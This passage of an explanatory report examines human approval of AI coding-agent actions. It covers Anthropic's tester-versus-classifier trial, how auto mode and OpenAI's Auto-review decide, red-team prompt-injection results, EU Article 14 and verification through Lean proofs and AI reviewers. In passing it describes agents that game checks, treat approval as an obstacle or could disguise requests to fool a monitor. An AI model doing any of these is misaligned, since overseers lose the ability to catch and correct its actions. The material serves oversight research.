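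| Requests before the reviewer tires | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that still run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results come from a model, and the pattern follows directly from its formula. Nobody observed a person tiring at this rate. One person labelled all the actions, and the measure of how much reviewers disagree about risk came from three language-model personas.

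Reviewers may also lose ability over months. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described how the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they would need to take over, so they are least prepared when they are most needed. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same applies to AI agents: "oversight degrades the overseer". A developer who used to clear the folder by hand would know that a backup program reads it. After a year of approving an agent's commands, the same developer may have forgotten this, and a new colleague may never have learned it.

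Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and later versions of the agent will produce more of them.

Their paper states a position and reports no new experiment. It draws on studies of skill loss with other kinds of automation, early research into AI-assisted writing, and developers' accounts of their own boredom. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that judging a search result is much easier than following a plan of many steps while an agent carries it out. That seems right, but it doesn't show how fast reviewers' skills decline. Measuring that would take a study that follows the same people for months.

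The paper's remedies include having reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's, grouping related actions so that people can judge them together, and giving reviewers regular practice at the task without AI. But people tend to dislike systems that make them think harder, and tracking how long each reviewer takes is a form of workplace surveillance.

### Freedom to refuse

Users can refuse any approval prompt, but refusing may stop the work and leave them to find another way to do it. Refusing is harder still if their employer measures them by how much they produce. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend removing such targets and giving the job of oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from the approval. A developer working alone has no one else to give that job to, so the person deciding whether to approve an action is also the one who wants the task done.

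If a user rejects a command to delete files, the agent may propose another command that does the same thing. Salerno and colleagues suggest that approval prompts should let users choose between rejecting a single action and ruling out the whole approach.

Claude Code users reject 3% of single requests but 39% of plans, perhaps partly because a plan is easier to refuse. Users read a plan in ordinary language before the work starts, and sending it back leads to a better one. When they have to approve a command in the middle of the work, they may have forgotten why the agent needs it. But people reject plans for many reasons, including taste, so the 39% doesn't show that they catch dangerous ones. An agent can also depart from a plan after the user approves it, yet Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent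 would do.

Many users avoid the approval prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands. Without an automated reviewer, these users would often have no review of the tool's actions before they run.

### The trial with 1,053 testers

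Anthropic published the most direct test of human approval in August 2026, when it announced the change to auto mode. The test compared people with the classifier, the language model that monitors actions in that mode. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

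Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
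| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal from either the tester or the classifier were enough to block a command, the two together would have blocked 943 commands, or just under 90%. That is about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. Testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16. Testers seem to have been worse at catching the commands that the classifier missed than the ones it caught, though six cases are too few to be sure.

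Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Part of this decline may be because testers who got through 50 prompts were quicker and less careful from the start. *Oversight Has a Capacity* assumes this kind of decline rather than measuring it. It also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, whereas Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If they had all stayed as alert as they were at the start, the overall rate would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%. Most of the failures therefore need some explanation other than tiredness within the session, such as habits that people brought with them or a prompt that gave them no reason to stop.

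The setting was artificial, which probably made people perform worse than they would at work. The code wasn't theirs, no customer would be harmed, and they were there to finish a paid task. An engineer reviewing a command that targets their company's own database may well be more careful. On the other hand, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and real mistakes are often harder to recognise.

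Anthropic was also testing its own product just as it made that product the default. The headline figures count only the commands that were correctly blocked, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. False alarms therefore matter too, and the 0.4% rate measured on real tool calls came from an earlier test. The gap is large enough that these problems probably don't explain all of it, but a repeat by an independent group, on the testers' own projects, would be more informative than another trial of the same kind.

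Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

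### How auto mode decides

Anthropic described the steps in March 2026, when auto mode was new.

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as one that permits any Python program, because they would let the most damaging commands skip the check.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, since the user can review and reverse them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code.
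3. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to the classifier's fast filter and, if flagged, to its slower second stage.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the decision returns to the person. If the agent is running where it can't ask anyone, the run ends.

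The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of earlier calls, because an attacker may have planted instructions in a web page or file. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious. The classifier was worse at judging overeager actions when Anthropic included the explanations and results.

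The classifier has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on untrusted code or services, bypass review, or interfere with other people's work. It checks each call against these rules, then against a short list of exceptions, and then checks whether the user authorised it. For example, a request to clean up branches doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. Since August, users who want to send code or secrets somewhere external have had to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

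In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. It could make the same error with the session files, because the developer did ask for a clean-up. The classifier also never sees the folder listing, so it can't detect that thirty of the files belong to visitors who ticked "keep me signed in". It might still block the command because "old" is vague, and the developer could then investigate and find the mistake.

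### How Auto-review decides

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more on a sandbox, a closed area where it can read files, edit one chosen folder and run local commands without network access. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. To do anything outside it, the agent has to ask for approval, and a second agent can now decide instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the second agent considers what the user wanted, the environment, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. This agent is meant to stop serious or hard-to-reverse harm, such as leaking secrets, deleting data, weakening security settings or running untrusted code. It can approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. OpenAI separates the two roles because the main agent, whose job is to finish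 the task, may treat an approval step as another obstacle.

If the reviewer refuses an action, it gives a reason, and the main agent either finds another way or stops to ask the user. Repeated refusals end the run. OpenAI illustrates the process with 10,000 actions from its own use of Codex.

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review, which approved them | 713 |
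| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With Auto-review, people faced 3 approval prompts instead of the 720 they would have faced under manual approval, so they could give each one much more thought.

The snapshot counts interruptions and doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. In other tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of invented overeager actions and approved 99.1% of a sample of real actions that users had approved. The second figure shows that Auto-review rarely blocks actions that users would allow, but it is weaker evidence that the approvals were right, since some of those users presumably approved actions without checking them. No one reviewed the 9,280 actions in the sandbox. If the session files were in the folder that the agent may edit, the deletion could run without being checked by Auto-review or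 the developer. In Claude Code, the same shell command would go to the classifier.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security, and that testers misled it into approving commands. They add that it isn't designed to catch a scheming model, which could make a request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

### Red-team results

In red-teaming, testers act as attackers to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Apollo Research, a UK AI safety research company, tested auto mode against synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had used some of the attacks to guide its changes, but Apollo had withheld others. On the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

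Anthropic also commissioned another firm, Trajectory Labs, to test attacks that plant instructions in material the agent reads. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each on the versions available in July 2026.

| Model and mode | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 5.83% |
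| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

Auto-review stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. None of the 720 attempts succeeded with Auto mode on, but that is mainly because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. Even if all the attempts were independent, this result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. The firm used its own connection to the browser, which lacked the safeguards that each company builds into its own version. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

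Willison, a programmer who has long warned about such attacks, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation of these results. He would rather run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm.

### Keeping people at irreversible steps

A classifier may catch far more than a person does, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still recommends human decisions at set points in a long run, while accepting that nobody can approve every action. Developers and users choose these points according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Developers may relax the requirements once an agent has shown that it is reliable.

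Reversibility matters because a later audit can't restore files that have no backup. The person approving an action may also know something that isn't in a classifier's input, such as a promise to a customer. Irreversible actions may also be few. If 20 of the developer's 10,000 weekly actions were irreversible, spending five minutes on each of those would take 100 minutes, compared with about 833 hours for all 10,000.

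The trial counts against this argument, because its testers failed on the kind of command that the gate is supposed to stop. For every 1,053 dangerous commands, they would have caught 6 that the classifier missed. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, each extra catch takes about 175,000 prompts, or 244 hours of work at five seconds a prompt. If people saw only a selection in which one action in 20 was dangerous, each extra catch would take about 3,500 prompts and five hours, which an employer might be willing to pay for to save a production database.

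Those figures hold only if people review the selected actions as poorly as the testers did. Supporters of the gate expect them to do much better when requests are rare, clear and important. That's reasonable, but Yan's second group had only ten requests, in plain language, and still approved almost half of the overreach. A prompt at an irreversible step probably has to require more than a click. It could show what will be lost and whether a backup exists, and ask the reviewer what assumption the approval rests on. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that question for high-stakes moments.

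Requiring approval for irreversible actions also depends on identifying them correctly. Yan built a program that labels an agent's tools by their consequences, and simulated a rule that should block a whole category. The program let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. Referring uncertain cases to a person lowered the first figure to 11% but raised the second to 7%. A track record of safe behaviour is also limited evidence that an agent can act without approval. An agent that has made 1,000 deletions without an accident could still have an accident rate of 0.3%, which is too high if one accident destroys the only copy of a customer's data.

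Archiving the session files instead of deleting them would avoid the irreversible step, but sending a message, making a payment or publishing a secret has no reversible substitute. Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems, even though its trial suggests that many users will review them poorly.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

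The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes some systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. An agent that tidies a web server would probably fall outside it. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do this must be able to:

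- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, known as automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or something similar.

The article doesn't require a person to approve each action. Its strictest rule is that when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for some police and border work.

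These duties cover much of what human approval depends on, including understanding and the power to refuse. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that organisations using high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 doesn't mention time to judge each case, although an overseer with five seconds per decision could hardly meet its other requirements. It also requires only that people can remain aware of automation bias, and awareness doesn't necessarily prevent it.

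None of these rules applies yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards for meeting them were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

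Whether a permission prompt satisfies human oversight rules will depend on how regulators test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A prompt with a working "deny" button could pass a checklist. In an experiment, testers would plant dangerous requests and count how many were denied. In Anthropic's trial, people who had a "deny" button approved 86% of the dangerous requests.

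## Checking work compared with producing it

Someone who approves a command has to judge it before it runs, often within seconds. Someone checking finished work can take longer, run the result and look at what changed. Verification means checking finished work against a requirement in its specification, which states what the work is supposed to do. For the session files, the requirement might be that every file with an expired login is gone and every other file is still there.

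Verification saves effort only if checking the work is easier than producing it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), the AI safety researcher Jan Leike gives as one of his reasons that checking is easier, which he calls "a very general principle that holds across many domains". How far the principle holds depends on the work and on the kind of check available.

### What each kind of check guarantees

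The table ranks four kinds of check by how much a pass guarantees.

| Kind of check | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The work meets the specification in every case | Mistakes in the specification |
| Tests | The work gives the right result in the cases tried | Every other case |
| Evidence from sources | The claims that someone traced agree with a record | Errors in the record, and claims nobody traced |
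| A reviewer's judgement | A competent reader found nothing wrong | Whatever the reader overlooked or misunderstood |

Suppose the clean-up agent writes a script to find expired logins. A formal proof would cover every possible date, whereas twenty tests could all pass even though the script fails on 29 February. The developer could also compare some of the deletions with the website's login records, or ask a colleague to read the script.

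The colleague's opinion is the weakest guarantee, but it can reveal a problem with the task itself, which the stronger checks assume is correct. Even if a proof shows that the script deletes exactly the expired session files, a colleague might know that the company has to keep those files for a fraud investigation.

### Why checking might be easier

One reason to expect checking to be easier is that testing a candidate answer can take less work than finding it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but multiplying a proposed pair takes a split second. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei writes that engineers may need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but people can quickly see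 whether it works.

They can see whether photos load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely. One failure proves that a program has a bug, but proving that it has none requires covering every case. Checking can even be harder than producing. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike discusses the example of a signature, which is easier to write than to recognise as genuine. Leike still expects checking to be easier in academic research, including research on AI alignment. Even where it is easier, checking may still take too much work when the developer's agents take 10,000 actions a week.

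Checking also becomes easier when someone points to a flaw. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT wrote a function that was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether a file's path began with "/safedir", so it would also have opened files in a folder called "/safedir2". A programmer might miss this mistake on several readings, but can confirm it in seconds once a reviewer has quoted the line.

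Some flaws can't be shown by quoting a line. If the clean-up script should check the backup program but doesn't, no line in the script shows the omission. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in a real program may also be spread over many lines and hard to explain, and they didn't study such bugs.

Work is also easier to check when the specification is clear. The rules of sudoku define what counts as a solution, so two people who check the same puzzle will reach the same verdict. They may disagree about the clean-up, because the instruction didn't define "old". They have to work out what it meant, as the agent did, before they can tell whether the agent was right.

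A check is also less reliable when the producer can influence it. Multiplying two primes to check a factorization gives the same result however persuasively someone presents them. But a reviewer who relies on an agent's summary sees only what the agent included, and an agent rewarded in training for passing a particular check may learn to pass it without doing the work properly. For a similar reason, Anthropic's auto mode removes the agent's explanations before a classifier judges its actions.

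### The proof that nobody read

A mathematical proof written for a computer to check comes closest to meeting all these conditions. One such proof, of the Riemann hypothesis, came out on 20 November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, all have real part 1/2. The zeta function encodes the distribution of prime numbers.

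The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis came without a paper to read (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At ten seconds a line, one person would need more than 23 working years to read it. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct in a joint statement on the Lean community blog, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

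*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean does this with a program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if the rules allow it. When Claude writes a proof in Lean, nobody has to understand its strategy or trust its account of the proof, because a single invalid step would make the check fail.

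Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. Hales estimates that the 500,000-line formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres, took roughly 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

People still had to make sure of four things: the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses, the axioms, and the proof checker.

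A computer can confirm that a proof proves its theorem, but not that the theorem is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by a mathematician who uses Lean, shows how easily the two can differ. Its example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. People would notice that error because nobody could prove the statement. An error that made a theorem too easy would be more dangerous, because the computer would still accept the proof.

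The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem had exactly this statement. The original release proves five theorems, whose statements take up only about twenty lines, according to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*.

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is correct only if Mathlib defines the zeta function correctly. Loeffler and Stoll describe that definition in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the definition assigns an arbitrary one. When Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, it made no exception for 1. Artificial Wasteland recounts that two other mathematicians noticed the problem.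 If the arbitrary value had been 0, Lean would have counted 1 as a zero off the critical line, and the formal statement would have been false. The value turned out to be about −0.977, so the original statement was fine, but Mathlib's version now excludes 1 anyway.

For other theorems, people have much more to read. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that were not in Mathlib when the Xena blog's author discussed it. Another AI-written proof classifies the finite simple groups, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. As of November, the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions.

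A proof may rely on axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. Someone could "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by adding it as an axiom, so checkers use Lean to list every axiom that a theorem depends on. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that this proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, can have bugs. In July 2026, it accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about a simple rule for whole numbers. Ramana Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited a programming mistake in the kernel. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated mistake there. De Moura, who created Lean, and colleagues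 posted a fix within an hour of the bug report.

The incident raised doubts about whether a second checker is much use. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on the blog Machine Logic, said its author knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the first had let through. Two days later, de Moura reported that a cybersecurity AI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, a second checker, caught all of them. So a second checker does help, provided its own bugs don't let the same faulty proof through.

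Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with a proof of their own reliability. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, supervised by the programmer Joachim Breitner. It accepted the 1.47 million definitions and theorems in the exported Riemann proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a machine running 64 threads. As de Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), the guarantee still depends on Lean's official kernel, which checked con-leche's own proof, on set theory being consistent, and on the compiler not having introduced a bug when it turned con-leche into a working program. Con-leche has also been translated into another programming language and the translation checked separately, so a single compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions.

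The checkers also had to be protected from the proof, since Lean code can run commands while it compiles. They therefore worked on an exported file that contains the proof steps but can't run anything. This precaution matters if an AI might try to cheat. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless asked to.

On 25 November, Anthropic's Luke Sernau and colleagues posted a version of the proof with only 76,000 lines, down from 17 million. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes the five statements proved as identical in both versions, so the part that people had to read was the same size. Few other methods fit the definition of scalable oversight so closely. Computers do have more to check as proofs grow, though, and de Moura warns that the independent checkers can't yet handle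 the billion-line libraries that some Lean users are proposing.

A verified proof may still leave people without an explanation. By 22 November, Rubinstein had used several AI systems to draft a 265-page guide to the argument, but the guide relied on thirteen statements it did not prove. A formal proof doesn't validate an accompanying paper either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's formal proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof published with it. The formal theorem is proved, but readers can't rely on the formal proof to confirm each step of the written one. In another OpenAI release, 290 papers came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of them didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

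### Why ordinary software is different

The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line, and mathematicians agree on what it means, although no one has proved it. Most software has no comparably short, agreed statement of what it should do. To prove that the clean-up script is correct, the developer would have to define when a login expires, which time zone applies, and what should happen if a visitor logs in while the script is running. Writing this down may take as much work as writing the script, and the developer can make the same mistakes in both.

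A partial specification is often more practical. The developer could ask for a proof that the script never deletes a logged-in visitor's file. The script might then leave files it should have deleted, but it could not log anyone out by mistake. The proof would depend on an accurate description of the server, including how the website records a login.

Most developers instead use tests, which are partial specifications made up of examples. Tests catch many errors with little effort, but an agent can change behaviour that no test covers. Developers rely on someone reading the code to check whatever the tests don't cover.

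### From CriticGPT to a working code reviewer

Before agents were common, OpenAI began training AI systems to help with that reading. CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues described in 2024, was a version of GPT-4 that commented on code written by ChatGPT. To train it, OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into working answers and to rate critiques by whether they identified those bugs.

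CriticGPT is an AI that critiques code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. It also caught substantially more of the bugs deliberately inserted into code than paid reviewers did, though the reviewers typically spent 50 minutes on each answer. But it reported more nonexistent problems than people did. People who edited its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did by itself. The code samples were short, and CriticGPT could not look at other files.

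*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI built for everyday use. It examines pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a team considers before adding them to the main code. By October 2025, it was handling every pull request inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 a day from outside the company.

Earlier AI reviewers usually saw only the changed lines and a little of the surrounding code. This is fast, but a change that looks right in isolation can break something elsewhere. If the clean-up agent renames the session folder, for example, the backup program may still look for the old name. With only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When Trębacz and colleagues let it search the whole repository (the project's collection of files) and run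 code, it caught more of the critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved its results further.

### When a comment is worth making

OpenAI chose to let the reviewer miss some bugs so that developers would trust the comments it did make, on the grounds that people bypass a noisy tool. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

P(correct) · C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) · C_false alarm

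Here C_saved is the loss that a correct comment prevents, C_verification is the effort of checking the comment, and C_false alarm is the further harm that a wrong comment does. Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a wrong comment wastes another 10. If p is the probability that the comment is correct, its expected value in minutes is 60p − 5 − 10(1 − p), or 70p − 15, which is positive when p is above 15/70, or about 21%. The table shows how the threshold changes with other invented values.

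| Type of comment | Minutes saved if correct | Minutes to check | Cost of a false alarm in minutes | Worth making above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 60 | 5 | 10 | 21% |
| Ordinary bug, when false alarms make developers ignore the tool | 60 | 5 | 60 | 54% |
| Serious bug | 600 | 5 | 10 | 2.5% |
| Serious bug that is hard to confirm | 600 | 60 | 10 | 11% |
| Spelling mistake in a note | 3 | 5 | 10 | Never |

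The formula also shows when precision should matter more than recall. In a program with ten bugs, a cautious reviewer might find six and raise four false alarms, while a thorough one might find nine and raise thirty. With the figures in the first row, the cautious reviewer saves 270 minutes and the thorough one saves 45. If each missed bug would take up 600 minutes, the cautious reviewer saves 3,510 minutes and the thorough one saves 4,905. A reviewer tuned for everyday convenience may therefore miss too many bugs in code that controls payments or deletes customer data. OpenAI lets teams adjust the balance with written instructions, and it favours recall in the automated checks it uses to train models, where no developer has to read the false alarms.

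Confirming a comment can take far longer than five minutes. In a talk, Trębacz (2025) described several comments that looked wrong but proved right after an hour of investigation. Even experienced engineers OpenAI had hired to evaluate the reviewer found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain.

### How well the reviewer works

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had written entirely by itself. Authors changed their code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on pull requests written by people. The rate for all comments within OpenAI was 52.7%.

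These rates suggest that many of the comments are useful, but they don't measure accuracy. An author may make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer, or postpone fixing a real bug. The rates also don't show how many bugs were in the 64% of Codex's pull requests that drew no comment. OpenAI also found that fewer pull requests needed bug fixes later. This is more direct evidence that the reviewer helps, though other things may have changed over the same period.

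Trębacz and colleagues also tested how much computation the reviewer needs. They collected bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then varied how many tokens the new reviewer could use. It found a large share of the serious bugs with a small fraction of the tokens the code's author had spent. More tokens mainly reduced false alarms and made its confidence more accurate. This supports the claim that finding a fault takes less work than writing the code.

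The advantage was smaller for code written by AI. The reviewer found a larger share of known bugs in human code at every budget, and its recall fell faster on Codex's code as the budget shrank. Companies may therefore save less on review as AI writes more of their code. The test included only bugs that an AI reviewer had already found, so it couldn't measure how many bugs such reviewers usually miss.

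Codex writes code and reviews it with the same underlying model, so the two roles may share blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to write code that its own review won't flag. They had seen no clear weakening of the review by late 2025, but they can't measure it directly. A more immediate risk is that teams treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. In the talk, Trębacz said that some people at OpenAI had started to do this.

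### Agents that inspect the result

A code reviewer examines what an agent wrote, while a verifier agent examines the outcome of a run without relying on the agent's report. If a shopping agent reports that it has bought a book, the verifier can open the order page and see whether the book is there.

In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) built VAGEN, a verifier for agents that operate a computer through its screen. VAGEN receives the task, the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, but not the agent's plans or analysis. If it can't tell from these whether the task succeeded, it looks at earlier screenshots. If it still can't tell, it runs commands or uses the computer itself, for example to check whether a file exists or a setting has changed. Most checks are short because VAGEN starts with the evidence that is easiest to get.

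Cui and colleagues tested VAGEN on 361 desktop tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both the agent and the verifier. The agent completed 55.9% of the tasks, according to the benchmark's test scripts, and took 28.5 steps on average. The verifier judged 83.1% of the runs correctly and took 17.4 steps on average. They take this as evidence that the tasks are easier to verify than to solve.

The step counts support that conclusion better than the percentages do. A verifier that always answered "success" would have been right 55.9% of the time, whereas an agent has almost no chance of completing a task by guessing. The test scripts also wrongly failed some successful runs. Measured against human judgement, the verifier was right 92.9% of the time. From the published precision and recall, it seems to have accepted roughly one in nine of the failed runs. That error rate may be good enough for choosing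 the best of several attempts, but it is high for a check on irreversible actions.

VAGEN's accuracy came partly from its access to the environment. Without the tools for running commands and using the computer, its agreement with the test scripts fell from 83.1% to 78.5%. Cui and colleagues also compared a method that judged only screenshots with one that also read the agent's text and actions, which helped less. On runs by a much weaker agent, reading them lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 85.3%, or about five runs, which they attribute to false statements in the agent's reasoning. On Claude's runs, it raised accuracy by one percentage point.

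A verifier agent could catch the session-file mistake, which is hard to see in the trace. It could compare the deleted files with the website's login records, or open the site as a test visitor who had ticked "keep me signed in" and see whether the login still worked. It should have read-only access so that it can't damage the server or alter the evidence. The developer could also run the clean-up on a copy of the server first and let the verifier inspect that copy, so that it can catch a mistake before any visitor is logged out.

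## How an agent's work is shown to the person checking it

A verifier agent can compare the deleted session files with the login records, but the developer still has to decide whether to accept the clean-up. Developers usually decide from what they see on a screen, such as the agent's closing message, a summary of its steps or the full trace. With a good display, people accept correct work and reject incorrect work, and checking takes less effort than doing the task themselves.

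Catching errors, accepting right work and saving time are each easy to achieve at the expense of the others. People who accept everything never reject right work but catch no errors, and people who redo the whole task catch most errors but save no time. A fair test of a display therefore includes both right and wrong results, and measures how often people accept each and how long they take.

### Transparency and legibility

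An agent's work is transparent if the person checking it can see everything the agent did, and legible if that person can find the step that determines whether the work is right. A complete trace of the clean-up is transparent because it contains both the thirty-day rule and the deletion command, but it isn't legible if those two lines are hard to find among dozens of folder listings and status messages. More detail can make them even harder to find, much as adding permission prompts leads to approval fatigue.

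In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web-browsing agents and marked the steps a person would need to see to check the answer, such as setting a filter or reading a price. The average run had about 12 steps, of which only 3 were needed. The rest were mostly failed attempts, abandoned searches and routine navigation. So legibility is a problem even with one short trace.

A better layout can help people find information faster. In a test of *AgentGUI* (2026), an interface for following long agent runs, eight people took 90 seconds on average to answer a question about a run, compared with 145 seconds on a standard dashboard. Both interfaces offered the same categories of information. But the participants were answering set questions, which is easier than noticing an error that nobody has mentioned.

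### Plausible and faithful accounts

A summary is quicker to read than a trace, but it may be wrong. An account of a run is plausible if it sounds right, and faithful if it matches what the agent did and why. According to *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers often use "faithful" more narrowly, to describe reasoning that reliably supports a model's answer.

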